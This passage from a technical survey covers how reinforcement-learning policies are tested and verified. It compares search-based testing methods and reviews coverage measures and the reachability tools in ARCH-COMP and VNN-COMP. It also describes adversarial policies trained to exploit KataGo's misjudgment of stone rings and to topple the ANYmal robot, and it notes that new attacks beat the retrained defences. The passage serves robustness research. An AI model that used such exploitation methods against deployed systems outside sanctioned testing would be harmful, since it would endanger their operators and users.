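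In Cart Pole, where the policy balances a pole on a moving cart, random testing needed 492 tests on average and MDPFuzz needed 2,341. Every successful run earns exactly 500 points there, so the reward does not show which successes were close to failure. A robustness score based on the pole's largest tilt would distinguish them. In Mountain Car, low-reward runs surround the failures, and MDPFuzz needed only 96 tests, while random testing needed 2,177. But MDPFuzz's count leaves out 2,000 preparatory runs, and including them would cancel nearly all of its advantage.

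Lin and colleagues' own method, PRT, spreads tests evenly over the starting conditions, beginning with those that a person expects to be hardest, such as a high initial speed. It uses no reward. Across four tasks, it needed between 63 and 525 tests, at least 58% fewer than random testing on each. In Mountain Car, it beat random testing even though the failures were not quite where the team had expected them.

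### Ranking tests with a learned model

If simulation is slow, quick predictions can help select which tests to run. *DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the log of the policy's training to train a *world model*, a network that predicts how a run will unfold. For each proposed test, the world model predicts the policy's actions, the resulting states, and the chance of failure. *DREAMTEST* then runs only the most promising tests in the simulator.

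Each method had 50 simulator runs, and only failures that were not already in the log counted. The best DreamTest search found 14.5 new failures in a parking task, 21.5 with a simulated humanoid robot and 12.2 in DonkeyCar, a driving simulator. The best searches using older predictors, which predict pass or fail directly from the starting conditions, found 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8. The difference for the humanoid could be due to chance. Predicting the whole run mattered most in DonkeyCar and made no clear difference for the humanoid, probably because its starting pose largely determines whether it falls.

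MDPFuzz and random testing found fewer than one new failure in parking and DonkeyCar, and at most four with the humanoid. This comparison favours DreamTest, because 50 runs give a fuzzer little chance to search, while the world model had already learned from thousands of logged runs. The DonkeyCar result for random testing is also oddly low. The final policy failed on 12.8% of the logged roads, so 50 similar roads should have produced about six failures. The random roads may have been easier than the logged ones.

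Excluding known failures was important. When a genetic algorithm started from logged failures in DonkeyCar, 33 of the 36.8 failures it found per attempt were exact copies of the logged ones. Earlier evaluations had counted such copies as discoveries.

### Is the test itself valid?

A search that chooses the starting conditions can produce tests that no policy could pass. For example, it could put the braking car 5 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, where stopping in time would require a deceleration of 40 m/s², about four times the acceleration of gravity. Kang and colleagues therefore counted a failure only if a second, independently trained policy succeeded in the same test. These second policies failed 0% of random tests on the two simple tasks and 2.5% in CARLA.

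Checking whether failing cases are solvable can remove a large share of a search's results. Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, ran MDPFuzz on four simplified Atari games and gave each failing case to a set of 15 strong policies. In Seaquest, 89% of the cases were passed by at least one of these policies, but in Space Invaders only 38% were. Betten and colleagues suspect that many of the remaining cases are impossible.

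Checking whether another policy can pass the same test discards a real failure if the two policies share a weakness. It may also keep a failure that starts from an unreachable state, because another policy may be able to pass from that state.

### Does higher coverage mean more failures found?

Coverage measures are meant to show how thoroughly the tests have explored a system. They count quite different things:

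- *Grid measures* divide the state space into cells and count the cells that tests entered. With ten intervals per variable, the car's distance and speed give 100 cells, while the 66 numbers that describe a CARLA test give 10⁶⁶.
- *Density measures*, such as the d in MDPFuzz, estimate how unusual a run is compared with earlier ones.
- *Neuron-activation measures* count the neurons in the policy's network whose output passed some threshold in at least one test.

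Each of these measures has a weakness. Some grid cells are unreachable, so 60% coverage could mean that tests entered every reachable cell or that they missed many. The density d is a product of hundreds of factors, so it can easily become tiny or huge. For example, 300 factors of 0.9 give about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, while 300 factors of 1.1 give about 3 × 10¹². Mazouni and Gotlieb found that most values were close to either zero or infinity, which leaves little information about degrees of novelty. Neuron activation doesn't measure coverage of the plant, so tests could activate every neuron in a braking policy without ever including a brake delay.

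Evidence that coverage predicts failures is weak. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports a weak correlation between coverage and robustness. It also cites a study in which adding inputs that raised coverage did not necessarily make the networks more robust. Mazouni and Gotlieb found no advantage from density guidance in their experiments. In Kang and colleagues' comparison, SeqDivFuzz, which relies mainly on state coverage, found the fewest failures on BipedalWalker and in CARLA.

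PRT's results suggest that spreading tests evenly over the starting conditions can help, but they do not separate this effect from the effect of starting with the hardest cases. A grid is still useful for showing which states no test has reached. For the braking car, the empty cell at 45 m and 20 m/s would be a reason to ask how the car could reach that state.

### When a search finds nothing

Sitorus and colleagues describe a convention of treating a system as safe if a finite search finds no failure, though they also say that falsification does not prove correctness. Lin and colleagues' experiments show that this convention can mislead. In Mountain Car, G-Model found no failure in 19 of 20 attempts of 100,000 tests each, although random testing of the same policy had found 56 failures in 100,000 tests.

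The rule of three does not apply to G-Model's attempts that found no failures, because its tests were concentrated in a few places rather than drawn at random. This was partly because its generator did not train properly, and the failures lay elsewhere. Applying the rule to one of those attempts would give an upper limit of 0.003% on the failure rate, when the true rate was about 0.056%. To get a valid limit, an evaluator has to make separate random runs or weight the search's runs by importance sampling.

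Even a search that works well can miss a failure by chance. Kötz and colleagues' method found a known violation of one requirement for the magnet in only 6 of 10 attempts, each limited to 10 experiments. A search may also stop at a low but positive score because every small change raises it, even if a failure lies further away. Like random testing, a search cannot find a failure that depends on something its inputs leave out.

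Repeating the same search is also an unreliable way to check a repair. Kang and colleagues retrained the BipedalWalker policy on failures that QDFuzz had found. QDFuzz then found 41.5% fewer failures than before, but random testing found 15% more and MDPFuzz found 31% more.

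## Can an opponent or a disturbance steer a policy into untested states?

An opponent can lead a policy into states that it would almost never enter by chance, and some very strong policies fail there. The strongest public Go program lost 97% of its games to an opponent that amateurs can beat. A simulated walking robot that stayed upright through 1,000 random trials fell every time a trained adversary chose the pushes. Retraining a policy against known attacks usually stops those attacks, but in Go, newly trained attacks kept succeeding.

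### Average case and worst case

A state's place in the reachable set doesn't depend on how likely it is. Let d be a whole sequence of disturbances, D the set of allowed sequences and P(d) the probability of d in normal use. F(d) is 1 if the policy fails under d and 0 if it doesn't. Then, for a fixed starting state:

average case: failure rate = Σ P(d)·F(d)

worst case: max F(d) over all d in D

If even one sequence of disturbances makes a policy fail, its worst-case failure rate is 1, even if that sequence adds almost nothing to the average failure rate. Suppose a robot receives 20 pushes, each from the left or the right, and falls only if every push comes from whichever side is worse at that moment. Random pushes make it fall about once in a million runs, but an opponent who knows which side is worse at each moment makes it fall in every run.

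An *adversarial policy* is a network that learns to choose these disturbances so that another policy, the *victim*, fails. Adaptive stress testing also trains a learner to choose disturbances, but rewards it for choosing probable ones. An adversarial policy gets no such reward, so only the limits on D keep its attacks realistic. Reachability theory can solve these contests exactly for small systems, but for large networks evaluators have to train an adversary and measure how often it makes the victim fail.

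In a board game, the rules are the plant and the opponent's legal moves are the disturbances. Go programs learn mostly by *self-play*, in which a program plays against copies of itself. Self-play covers the positions that arise when both sides play in the same strong style. A different opponent can legally steer the game into other positions.

### An adversary for KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling its last *liberty*, an empty point next to the group. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, combines a neural network with a tree search that looks ahead. The number of *visits* measures how much it searches before each move.

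In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. The adversary started from random weights and learned only from its own moves in games against KataGo. Its tree search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained adversary would lose every game to the full program, so training started with early versions of KataGo and moved on to later ones, then to versions with more search.

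The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The team added a rule against premature passing, and this adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games. The team then trained a second adversary against the repaired program, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The second adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. Using only 600 visits per move, it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting that Wang and colleagues estimate is much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists some positions where KataGo could not find the right move even with a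 billion visits.

The adversary plays Go badly enough that human amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo only because KataGo misjudges the rings. KataGo typically puts its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

One member of the team, a Go expert, studied the games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, and a human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Others have since used the attack against several other Go programs.

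These wins also give a lower bound on KataGo's *exploitability*, which is how much better the best possible opponent does against a policy than against a perfect player. If both sides played perfectly and took each colour equally often, each would win half the games, so a 97% win rate implies an exploitability of at least 47 percentage points. An adversary can't establish an upper bound, because a stronger one may exist.

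### Why KataGo misjudged the rings

David Wu, KataGo's creator, proposed an explanation in a comment on *Go has been un-solved*. KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer passed information only between neighbouring points. Wu thinks it learned to count a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. This works if the group branches like a tree, but in a ring the totals can keep circulating, so the same liberties are counted repeatedly. KataGo would then overestimate the ring's safety.

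Wu found that changing a position just enough to break the ring usually removed the error, even when the stones inside stayed surrounded. He also estimated that large, vulnerable rings arise naturally in fewer than one game in 1,000, so self-play did little to train the network to use a better method. He was more than 70% confident in the overall explanation.

A later experiment counts against the part about convolution. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network in which distant points on the board can exchange information directly. The program played at the level of top human players but also lost to ring attacks. The researchers think self-play is the most likely remaining cause, which fits Wu's point about rare training data.

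### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

The transformer was one of three defences that Tseng and colleagues tested. Another came from KataGo's developers. In December 2022, they began training with 0.08% of self-play games starting from hand-made ring positions, and they later raised that share to a few tenths of a percent. The retrained program reliably beat the original adversary, so Tseng and colleagues trained new adversaries.

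The remaining defence alternated between training the victim against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved victim. After nine rounds, the victim beat all the earlier adversaries, but not the last one or a new one trained separately.

| Defence | New attack | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 network | "Gift" attack | 91% at 512 visits |
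| Hand-made positions, December 2023 network | Ring attack | 65% at 4,096 visits |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 network | Ring attack | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last adversary in the series | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Newcomer, also a ring attack | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 78% at 65,536 visits |

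The defences made attacks harder. According to *Beyond the Board*, the team's own summary, the ring attack on the December 2023 network won only 27% of games when KataGo searched with 65,536 visits. But attacks often took little computing power compared with training the victim. The new attacker needed less than 5% of the computing power used to train the victim it beat.

To a human player, the new ring attacks are only slight variations on the old one and no harder to stop, but this is not true for KataGo. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, its developer attributed the difference to the enormous number of situations created by variations in a ring's size, its liberties and whether the stones inside are alive. According to the developer, self-play covers ordinary fights well enough for KataGo to learn general rules, but includes too few rings for it to learn general rules about them.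 Each adversary then finds one or two of the remaining weaknesses and does not search for more.

In the gift attack, which doesn't use a ring, KataGo gives up two stones as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier board positions forbids the recapture. The same shape is common in normal games, where a different order of moves makes it harmless. The state should therefore include the history of the game, since the danger depends on it. An evaluator who tracked only board shapes would have counted this one as tested.

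### KataGo in 2026

Since these experiments, KataGo's main training run has begun using new transformer models, and the project's training site reported in September 2026 that the run was going well. The earlier transformer's losses to adversaries suggest that changing the architecture alone will not remove the weakness. A fair test of the new models would require training an adversary against them, because old adversaries usually do badly against networks that have trained on their attacks.

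Two reports from 2026 describe humans beating Go programs, but neither provides such a test. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in July with a two-stone head start. The program estimated his chance of winning at 99% before the first move, and he won the deciding game by playing steadily and avoiding fights. 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) covers a livestream in which Ke Jie, an eight-time world champion, said that people can now beat the strongest programs with deliberately foolish, chaotic moves, even after giving the programs a nine-stone head start. The method he described resembles the earlier attacks, but he gave no win rates.

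### Making a walking robot fall

A walking robot usually has no opponent, but an evaluator can train one to control the pushes, sensor errors and commands that the robot might encounter. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this with ANYmal, a four-legged robot weighing about 50 kg.

The first attack targeted a simple policy that walked on flat ground in simulation. The adversary could push the robot's body forwards, backwards or sideways with up to 100 newtons of force. Four standard tests with random pushes caused no falls in 1,000 trials, while the learned adversary caused a fall every time. The rule-of-three upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate can be correct for those random pushes even though the worst-case failure rate is 100%.

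The second policy was much stronger. It had helped a team win a robotics competition in underground tunnels and caves, and it rarely failed in the real world. Here the adversary could change three things:

- the commanded speed, by up to 0.5 m/s, and the commanded turning rate, by up to 0.5 radians per second;
- the robot's estimate of its own orientation, by up to 3°;
- the forces on its feet, by up to 15 newtons.

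Shi and colleagues let each value change by at most a tenth of its maximum every 0.02 seconds, so an orientation error needed at least 0.2 seconds to grow from zero to its maximum of 3°. They also penalised jerky attacks, because real sensor errors seldom jump back and forth.

When the adversary's reward was the opposite of the walking policy's, it made the robot walk badly but not fall. The adversary did make the robot fall when it instead lost points for every step the robot stayed up and gained points for tilting or shaking the robot or overloading its motors.

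No single type of disturbance could make the stronger policy fall, but any two of the three together could. A test that varies one disturbance at a time would have missed these failures. Timing may be part of the reason two disturbances succeeded where one did not. According to the survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a robot is less stable while some of its feet are off the ground, so even a small disturbance can bring it down if it comes at the right moment.

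Shi and colleagues then repeated the attack on the real robot, using only commands and orientation errors. The robot lost its balance with errors of up to 3° but stayed upright with errors of up to 2°. Both results matched those in simulation.

People found such attacks difficult. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the simple policy in simulation, and only three managed it. Their attacks took between 4 and 11.5 seconds on average, compared with 1.4 seconds for a learned adversary under similar restrictions.

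### What retraining fixed

Shi and colleagues deliberately left a gap when they retrained the simple policy, using an adversary that could push sideways in only one direction. A new adversary that could push from both sides made the policy fall again, mainly by pushing from the side the first adversary could not.

They retrained the stronger policy in simulation, replacing the usual random disturbances with learned attacks 5% of the time. New adversaries then failed to make the robot fall, even with orientation errors of up to 5°. The real robot also withstood these attacks while a person gave it extra pushes. It followed speed commands about as well as it had before the retraining.

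This result is better than any the Go defences achieved, but it comes from fewer rounds of attack. Each of the team's training runs tended to settle on one strategy, and changing the adversary's reward exposed other problems, such as the body hitting a front leg. A failed attack on the retrained robot therefore doesn't rule out other weaknesses.

Later work has extended these methods to humanoid robots. *Keep on Going* (2025) trains an adversary that can disturb both the sensors and the motors, but only for a limited number of steps. The paper argues that if disturbances are spread evenly over time, most are wasted because they occur when the robot is stable. The limit forces the adversary to find the few moments when the robot is vulnerable, and the robot then trains against those attacks.

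*ADAPT* (2026) gives a humanoid's policy a running estimate of the outside forces on its joints. This policy handled pushes better than an otherwise identical one without the estimate. The team also tested the real robot with a person pushing it and with weights of 1 to 4 kg on one hand. No adversary chose these disturbances, so the tests show better performance under typical ones but do not measure the worst case.

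*Bridge the Gap* (2025) notes that most studies of legged robots consider only sensor noise and pushes to the body. It studies ground that moves up and down, including a 13-metre bridge that a four-legged robot had to cross.

### Are these failures artificial?

One objection is that such failures need an opponent with a copy of the policy and a great deal of computing power, and will hardly ever happen otherwise. KataGo's history supports this, since players had used the program since 2019 and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before they did. Shi and colleagues also point out that a push of 10,000 newtons would topple any 50 kg robot without revealing anything useful about its policy.

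In cooperative tasks, an unrestricted adversary can sabotage the work. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) avoids this by restricting the adversary to behaviour that would make sense with some possible partner. In a simulated kitchen, such an adversary exposed a policy that relied on both cooks walking around each other clockwise. When its partner walked counterclockwise, the partner blocked its way and both stood still, each waiting for the other to move. An ordinary partner could easily cause the same failure.

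The rings of stones that defeat KataGo can also form by chance. Wu says that a notable case comes up in top professional play every few years. Ordinary play can therefore reach these positions, but this doesn't show how often KataGo would lose from them against opponents who don't know the weakness.

The sensor errors the adversary used against the walking robot were realistic in size. Shi and colleagues measured the real robot's orientation estimate on a flat indoor floor and found that its error peaked at almost 3°, and such errors tend to grow on rough or slippery ground. But the adversary also chose when the errors occurred and combined them with awkward commands, and nobody has measured how often such timing and combinations occur by chance.

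The retrained robot provides some evidence that the attacks exposed a more general weakness. It kept its balance on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, two surfaces the adversary had never used, while the original policy quickly lost its balance on both. But these were demonstrations and did not measure a failure rate.

The importance of a worst-case failure depends on the policy's operating conditions. Anyone can play against a public Go bot and repeat a winning trick, so its worst-case failure can become common within days. For a robot in a closed warehouse, the evaluator also needs to know how likely the sequence of events that causes the failure is, which an adversary's success rate does not measure.

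## How can all reachable states be checked without testing each one?

A program can compute where the policy and the plant take a whole set of starting states, instead of simulating each state separately. If none of the resulting sets contains a failure, no rollout from the starting set can fail, even one that was never run. However, the computed sets are usually larger than the true ones and can grow until no proof is possible. In a 2026 comparison, the leading tools produced such proofs for networks of at most a thousand neurons, over at most 20 seconds of motion, and often from very small starting sets.

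### Following a set instead of a single run

*Forward reachability analysis* begins with the set of allowed starting states and repeats two steps. It works out every command the policy could give in the current set, and then every state the plant could enter under those commands and the allowed disturbances. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, write this as a recursion:

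R₀ = X₀, Rₜ₊₁ = f(Rₜ; π)

Here X₀ is the starting set, and f applies one step of the closed loop to every state in Rₜ.

For the braking car, X₀ is a rectangle: 60 to 100 m from the obstacle, at 10 to 20 m/s. If the brakes do nothing for 0.75 s, the car covers between 7.5 and 15 m. It is then 45 to 92.5 m away, still at 10 to 20 m/s. This rectangle contains the state that every test missed, 45 m away at 20 m/s. It also contains 45 m at 10 m/s, which is impossible at that moment because a car at that speed has covered only 7.5 m. The rectangle is therefore an *over-approximation*, a set that contains every reachable state and usually some unreachable ones.

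Tools compute over-approximations because networks and nonlinear plants turn sets of states into shapes too complicated to compute exactly. The over-approximations still provably contain every reachable state, by an induction that Xie and Alanwar (2026) give in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*. If the computed set at one step contains every state reachable at that step, and the tool encloses every state that can follow from that set, then the next computed set contains every state reachable at the next step.

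A method is *sound* if a requirement always holds when the method reports that it does. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it settles every question one way or the other. Closed-loop tools are generally sound but incomplete, so they return one of three results:

- *Verified*: the computed sets satisfy the requirement.
- *Falsified*: the tool found a particular rollout that violates it.
- *Unknown*: the tool managed neither.

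An overlap between a computed set and the unsafe states does not falsify anything, because the overlap may contain only unreachable states.

### How a stable system can look unstable

Consider a plant with a single state variable x and a policy with a single neuron:

x′ = x + u, u = −0.5·ReLU(x)

ReLU(x) equals x when x is positive and zero otherwise, and it is the most common nonlinear part of the networks in this section. As long as x is positive, the command halves it at every step, so x approaches zero.

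Interval arithmetic, the simplest way to compute with sets, records only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. If x lies between 1 and 2, then u lies between −1 and −0.5. Adding the lowest values of x and u gives 0, and adding the highest gives 1.5, so the next interval is [0, 1.5]. The table continues the calculation.

| Step | True set | Interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [1, 2] | [1, 2] |
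| 1 | [0.5, 1] | [0, 1.5] |
| 2 | [0.25, 0.5] | [−0.75, 1.5] |
| 3 | [0.125, 0.25] | [−1.5, 1.5] |
| 4 | [0.0625, 0.125] | [−2.25, 1.5] |

The true set shrinks towards zero, while the lower end of the computed interval falls by 0.75 at every step. If any x below −2 counted as a failure, the tool would return "unknown" after four steps, even though x never goes below zero in the real system.

The mistake is in the addition, which combines the command −1 with x = 1 as well, although the command is −1 only when x is 2. Everett and colleagues criticise earlier methods for the same reason, since a policy would hardly ever give both of its most extreme commands in the same state. Their method keeps the link between state and command and splits the starting set. It reduced the over-approximation by a factor of five, in 1/150 of the computing time of a leading earlier method.

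### Keeping the link between state and command

One way to keep the link is to write every quantity in terms of the same unknown. Let x = 1.5 + 0.5a, where a ranges from −1 to 1. The command is then u = −0.75 − 0.25a, and adding the two gives x′ = 0.75 + 0.25a. This gives the exact interval, [0.5, 1], because x and u share the same a and part of it cancels.

A *zonotope* does this in any number of dimensions. It consists of a centre point plus several fixed directions, each multiplied by its own factor between −1 and 1. For the car without brakes, with factors a and b, the distance is s = 68.75 + 20a − 3.75b and the speed is v = 15 + 5b. At 10 m/s, b is −1 and the distance is at least 52.5 m, so the zonotope excludes the impossible state at 45 m.

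Other representations keep more of the link, usually at a higher cost:

- A *polynomial zonotope* also allows powers and products of the factors, so it can describe curved sets.
- A *star set* adds linear constraints on the factors, so a tool can cut the set along a plane.
- A *Taylor model* is a polynomial plus an interval that covers everything the polynomial gets wrong. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, use it for the plant's motion.
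- *Linear bound propagation* encloses the network's output between two linear functions of its input. CROWN is the best-known version.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how CROWN works. Suppose the requirement is that some output F(x) stays positive for every x in a box. CROWN starts at the output and moves back through the layers, replacing each nonlinear operation with one straight line above it and one below. At the input, this leaves a bound of the form

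F(x) ≥ a·x + b for every x in the box

A linear function is lowest at a corner of the box, and the signs of the coefficients in a determine which corner. If the value there is positive, F is positive in the whole box. The calculation takes about as long as one gradient calculation in training, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

### When a ReLU could go either way

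If all the inputs that can reach a ReLU are positive, it passes them on unchanged, and if all are negative, it outputs zero. Both cases are linear and need no approximation. Errors arise when the input can range from a negative value L to a positive value H, because the ReLU then has a kink inside the range. CROWN encloses the kink between two lines:

αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ H(x − L)/(H − L), for any α from 0 to 1

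Suppose the one-neuron example starts from [−1, 2] instead. Negative states stay where they are and positive ones halve, so the true next set is [−1, 1]. Interval arithmetic gives [−2, 2]. The two lines give [−1, 1] if α is 1, but [−1, 2] if α is 0. The tool α,β-CROWN tunes these slopes automatically for each neuron.

A zonotope needs an extra factor, b, to cover the gap between the lines. The next state becomes 1/6 + a − b/6, which ranges from −1 to 1.33. Each undecided ReLU adds another factor like b and a little more error.

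Star sets can avoid the error by splitting the set at x = 0 and computing the exact output for [−1, 0] and [0, 2] separately. But each undecided ReLU can double the number of pieces, so n of them can produce up to 2ⁿ pieces. The tool NNV therefore starts with looser calculations and uses the exact one only if they fail.

No method is likely to avoid this growth in every case, because verifying a ReLU network is *NP-complete*. A benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) shows why verification is so hard by turning logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, and each network input stands for one of these values. One output reaches 1 only if all the conditions hold, and another is positive unless every input is exactly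 0 or 1.

Proving that the network never produces a "solved" output therefore proves that the puzzle has no solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would be fast on every such puzzle, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. This limit concerns the worst case, however, and four tools solved all 100 puzzles in the benchmark, which had up to 100 variables.

### Errors that build up over many steps

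A tool can lose precision between steps even if it handles the network exactly. Suppose a plant rotates its state by 45° around the origin at each step. The tool starts with an upright square of states and encloses each rotated square in a new upright one, which must be 1.41 times as wide to contain the corners. After eight steps, every state is back where it started, but the computed square is 16 times as wide as the true one.

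Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab (2022), in *One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems*, studied an alternative that treats several steps as one long network and encloses only the final result. They proved that this never gives looser bounds than going step by step for a broad class of methods, including CROWN's backward calculation. However, the network becomes t times as large for t steps, and other methods can give looser bounds, as happened with a simulated oscillator when they carried bounds forward through the layers.

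Taylor models also have trouble with wide sets, because a Taylor polynomial matches a function at the centre of the set and may be far off at the edges. Xie and Alanwar give the example of 1/(1 + 25x²) for x between −1 and 1. With a polynomial of degree 10, the Taylor enclosure is 30 million times as wide as the true range, and adding more terms widens it further. A Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree, which fits the whole interval instead of one point, gives an enclosure 1.3 times as wide as the true range.

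Controllers that switch smoothly but sharply between two modes have the same difficulty, and it is worst at the switching point. Changing the type of polynomial turned some of Xie and Alanwar's results from "unknown" into proofs, but it made no difference for plants whose laws of motion are themselves polynomials.

### Splitting the starting set

These errors all shrink when the sets are smaller, so tools often split the starting set into pieces and analyse each one separately. With [1, 2] split into ten equal pieces, the interval arithmetic results after one step together cover [0.45, 1.05], which is much closer to the true [0.5, 1] than the [0, 1.5] computed without splitting. Smaller pieces also leave fewer ReLUs undecided.

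Li and colleagues describe how α,β-CROWN does this by *branch and bound*. The program computes bounds for a box and discards the box if they prove that it meets the requirement. Otherwise, it halves the box and tries again on each half. It may cut the longest side or the side that contributes most to the uncertainty in the bound. It also searches the remaining boxes for counterexamples, which can be easier to find in a small box.

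The computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables. Splitting each variable's range into ten gives 10,000 pieces for four variables and a trillion for the 12 variables of a drone. In practice, tools split only the variables that matter most. CROWN-Reach, a closed-loop tool based on CROWN, divided one drone's starting set into 1,024 pieces by splitting the three position coordinates and one velocity, and the proof still took 58 minutes.

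### What four tools could prove in 2026

That drone comes from ARCH-COMP, a friendly yearly competition for tools that verify closed loops. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of four tools on 12 benchmarks, all run on the same hardware. Each benchmark specifies a plant, one or more networks, a starting set, a requirement and a time limit for the motion.

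One easy case was adaptive cruise control, where the car in front suddenly slows down and the following car has to keep a safe distance for 5 seconds. All four tools took about 3 seconds or less to prove that it does. The table shows harder cases for three of the tools.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone reaches and holds a height | Verified, 33 s | Verified, 3,466 s | Unknown |
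| Double pendulum stays within loose limits | Unknown | Verified, 67 s | Verified, 825 s |
| Robot navigation, standard controller | Verified, 411.6 s | Verified, 135 s | Unable to verify |
| Robot navigation, robust controller | Verified, 2.3 s | Verified, 22 s | Verified, 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft docking | Unknown | No result | Unknown |
| Cart balancing a pole | Verified for a smaller starting set, 227 s | Unknown | No result |

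No tool was best on every problem. CORA was about 100 times faster than CROWN-Reach on the drone but could not reach a verdict on the double pendulum, which the other two tools verified. An evaluator who gets "unknown" from one tool therefore has good reason to try another.

In the docking task, a spacecraft has to stay below a speed limit that depends on its distance from the target. CORA's simulated runs looked stable, but its computed sets grew so much over the 40 seconds that the result was inconclusive. JuliaReach found a proof only after halving the range of starting velocities.

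The cart is difficult to verify because its network issues a new command every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in 10 seconds, and each step can add error. CORA succeeded after shrinking the starting set to 40% of its width in each of four variables, which leaves 2.6% of the volume. JuliaReach's proof for the drone needed a starting set a hundredth as wide in each of six variables, which leaves a trillionth of the volume.

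Finding failures was often quicker. Three tools showed that an airplane controller and a second double-pendulum controller violate their requirements, each in less than 7 seconds. JuliaReach started from the highest allowed value of every variable, and the violations appeared within 7 and 18 control periods. CORA runs random simulations first. If one violates a requirement, CORA repeats it with set calculations, because ordinary simulations contain numerical errors.

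Some results also depended on how a tool modeled the benchmark. The fourth tool, immrax, models the network as updating its command continuously instead of at fixed intervals. Under that model, a single-pendulum controller violated its requirement, although the other three tools had verified it.

The VerticalCAS benchmark concerns an aircraft descending towards another about 130 feet below. The full requirement covers every acceleration the pilot might choose in response to the network's advice, but the tools checked only fixed strategies. At a descent rate of 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach verified the system for a pilot who always picks the middle option and falsified it for one who always picks the option that brings the aircraft closer together.

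### How small are the starting sets?

Many of the proofs cover only a tiny part of the conditions a real system would meet. In the unicycle benchmark, a simple model of a car has to reach the origin from about 10 units away. Its starting position can vary by only 0.05 in each direction, and its heading and speed by 0.01 each.

Covering a range of one unit in all four variables would require 20 × 20 × 100 × 100, or 4 million, starting sets of this size. CORA takes 8 seconds per set, so checking them all would take about a year of computing, even if every proof succeeds. Larger sets might also work, but JuliaReach had to split this small one into 21 pieces.

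Other benchmarks allow more variation in some variables than in others. In the cruise-control task, the lead car's position varies by 20 m but each car's speed by only 0.2 m/s. The drone can start anywhere in a cube 0.8 m wide, but it always starts level and not rotating, so none of these results covers a drone that starts with a slight tilt.

Progress on these problems has been slow. The organisers used the same 12 benchmarks in 2025, and the lists of verified, falsified and unknown cases hardly changed. Some proofs did become faster, and JuliaReach's time for the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14.

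### Larger networks without the plant

Verification tools can handle far larger networks when the networks are tested in isolation, as they are in the verification competition VNN-COMP. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Each property concerned small changes to an image. The table shows four of the competition's control benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Questions | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Counterexamples found | Tools that answered every question |
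|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 186 | 139 | 47 | 3 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 12 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Stability of a two-dimensional drone | 80 | 68 | 12 | 2 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 50 | 34 | 16 | 1 |

The tools have become much faster at answering the collision-avoidance questions. When researchers first posed them, some took days and others never finished, but the 2026 limit was 116 seconds per question. These questions still concern open-loop properties, whereas the certificate and drone benchmarks build a model of the plant into the network, so each question covers the policy and the plant together.

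The cruise-control results also conflict on at least one of the 50 questions. Two other tools found counterexamples for 17 questions, so at most 33 could be proved, but α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs. The most likely cause is rounding error, since the rules accepted counterexamples that missed the exact threshold by up to 0.0001.

Verification tools can also have bugs, even if the method they implement is sound. In the competition's main track, Ladner and colleagues counted 94 wrong results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, had none and came second overall. The organisers want every tool to eventually back up a "verified" result with a proof that a separate program can check.

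### Training policies that are easier to verify

Developers can also train the policy to be easier to analyse. The two navigation controllers in ARCH-COMP have the same architecture, and both must avoid an obstacle and reach a goal. Developers trained the standard controller on individual states and the robust one on small sets of states, so that its training accounted for everything the policy might do within each set.

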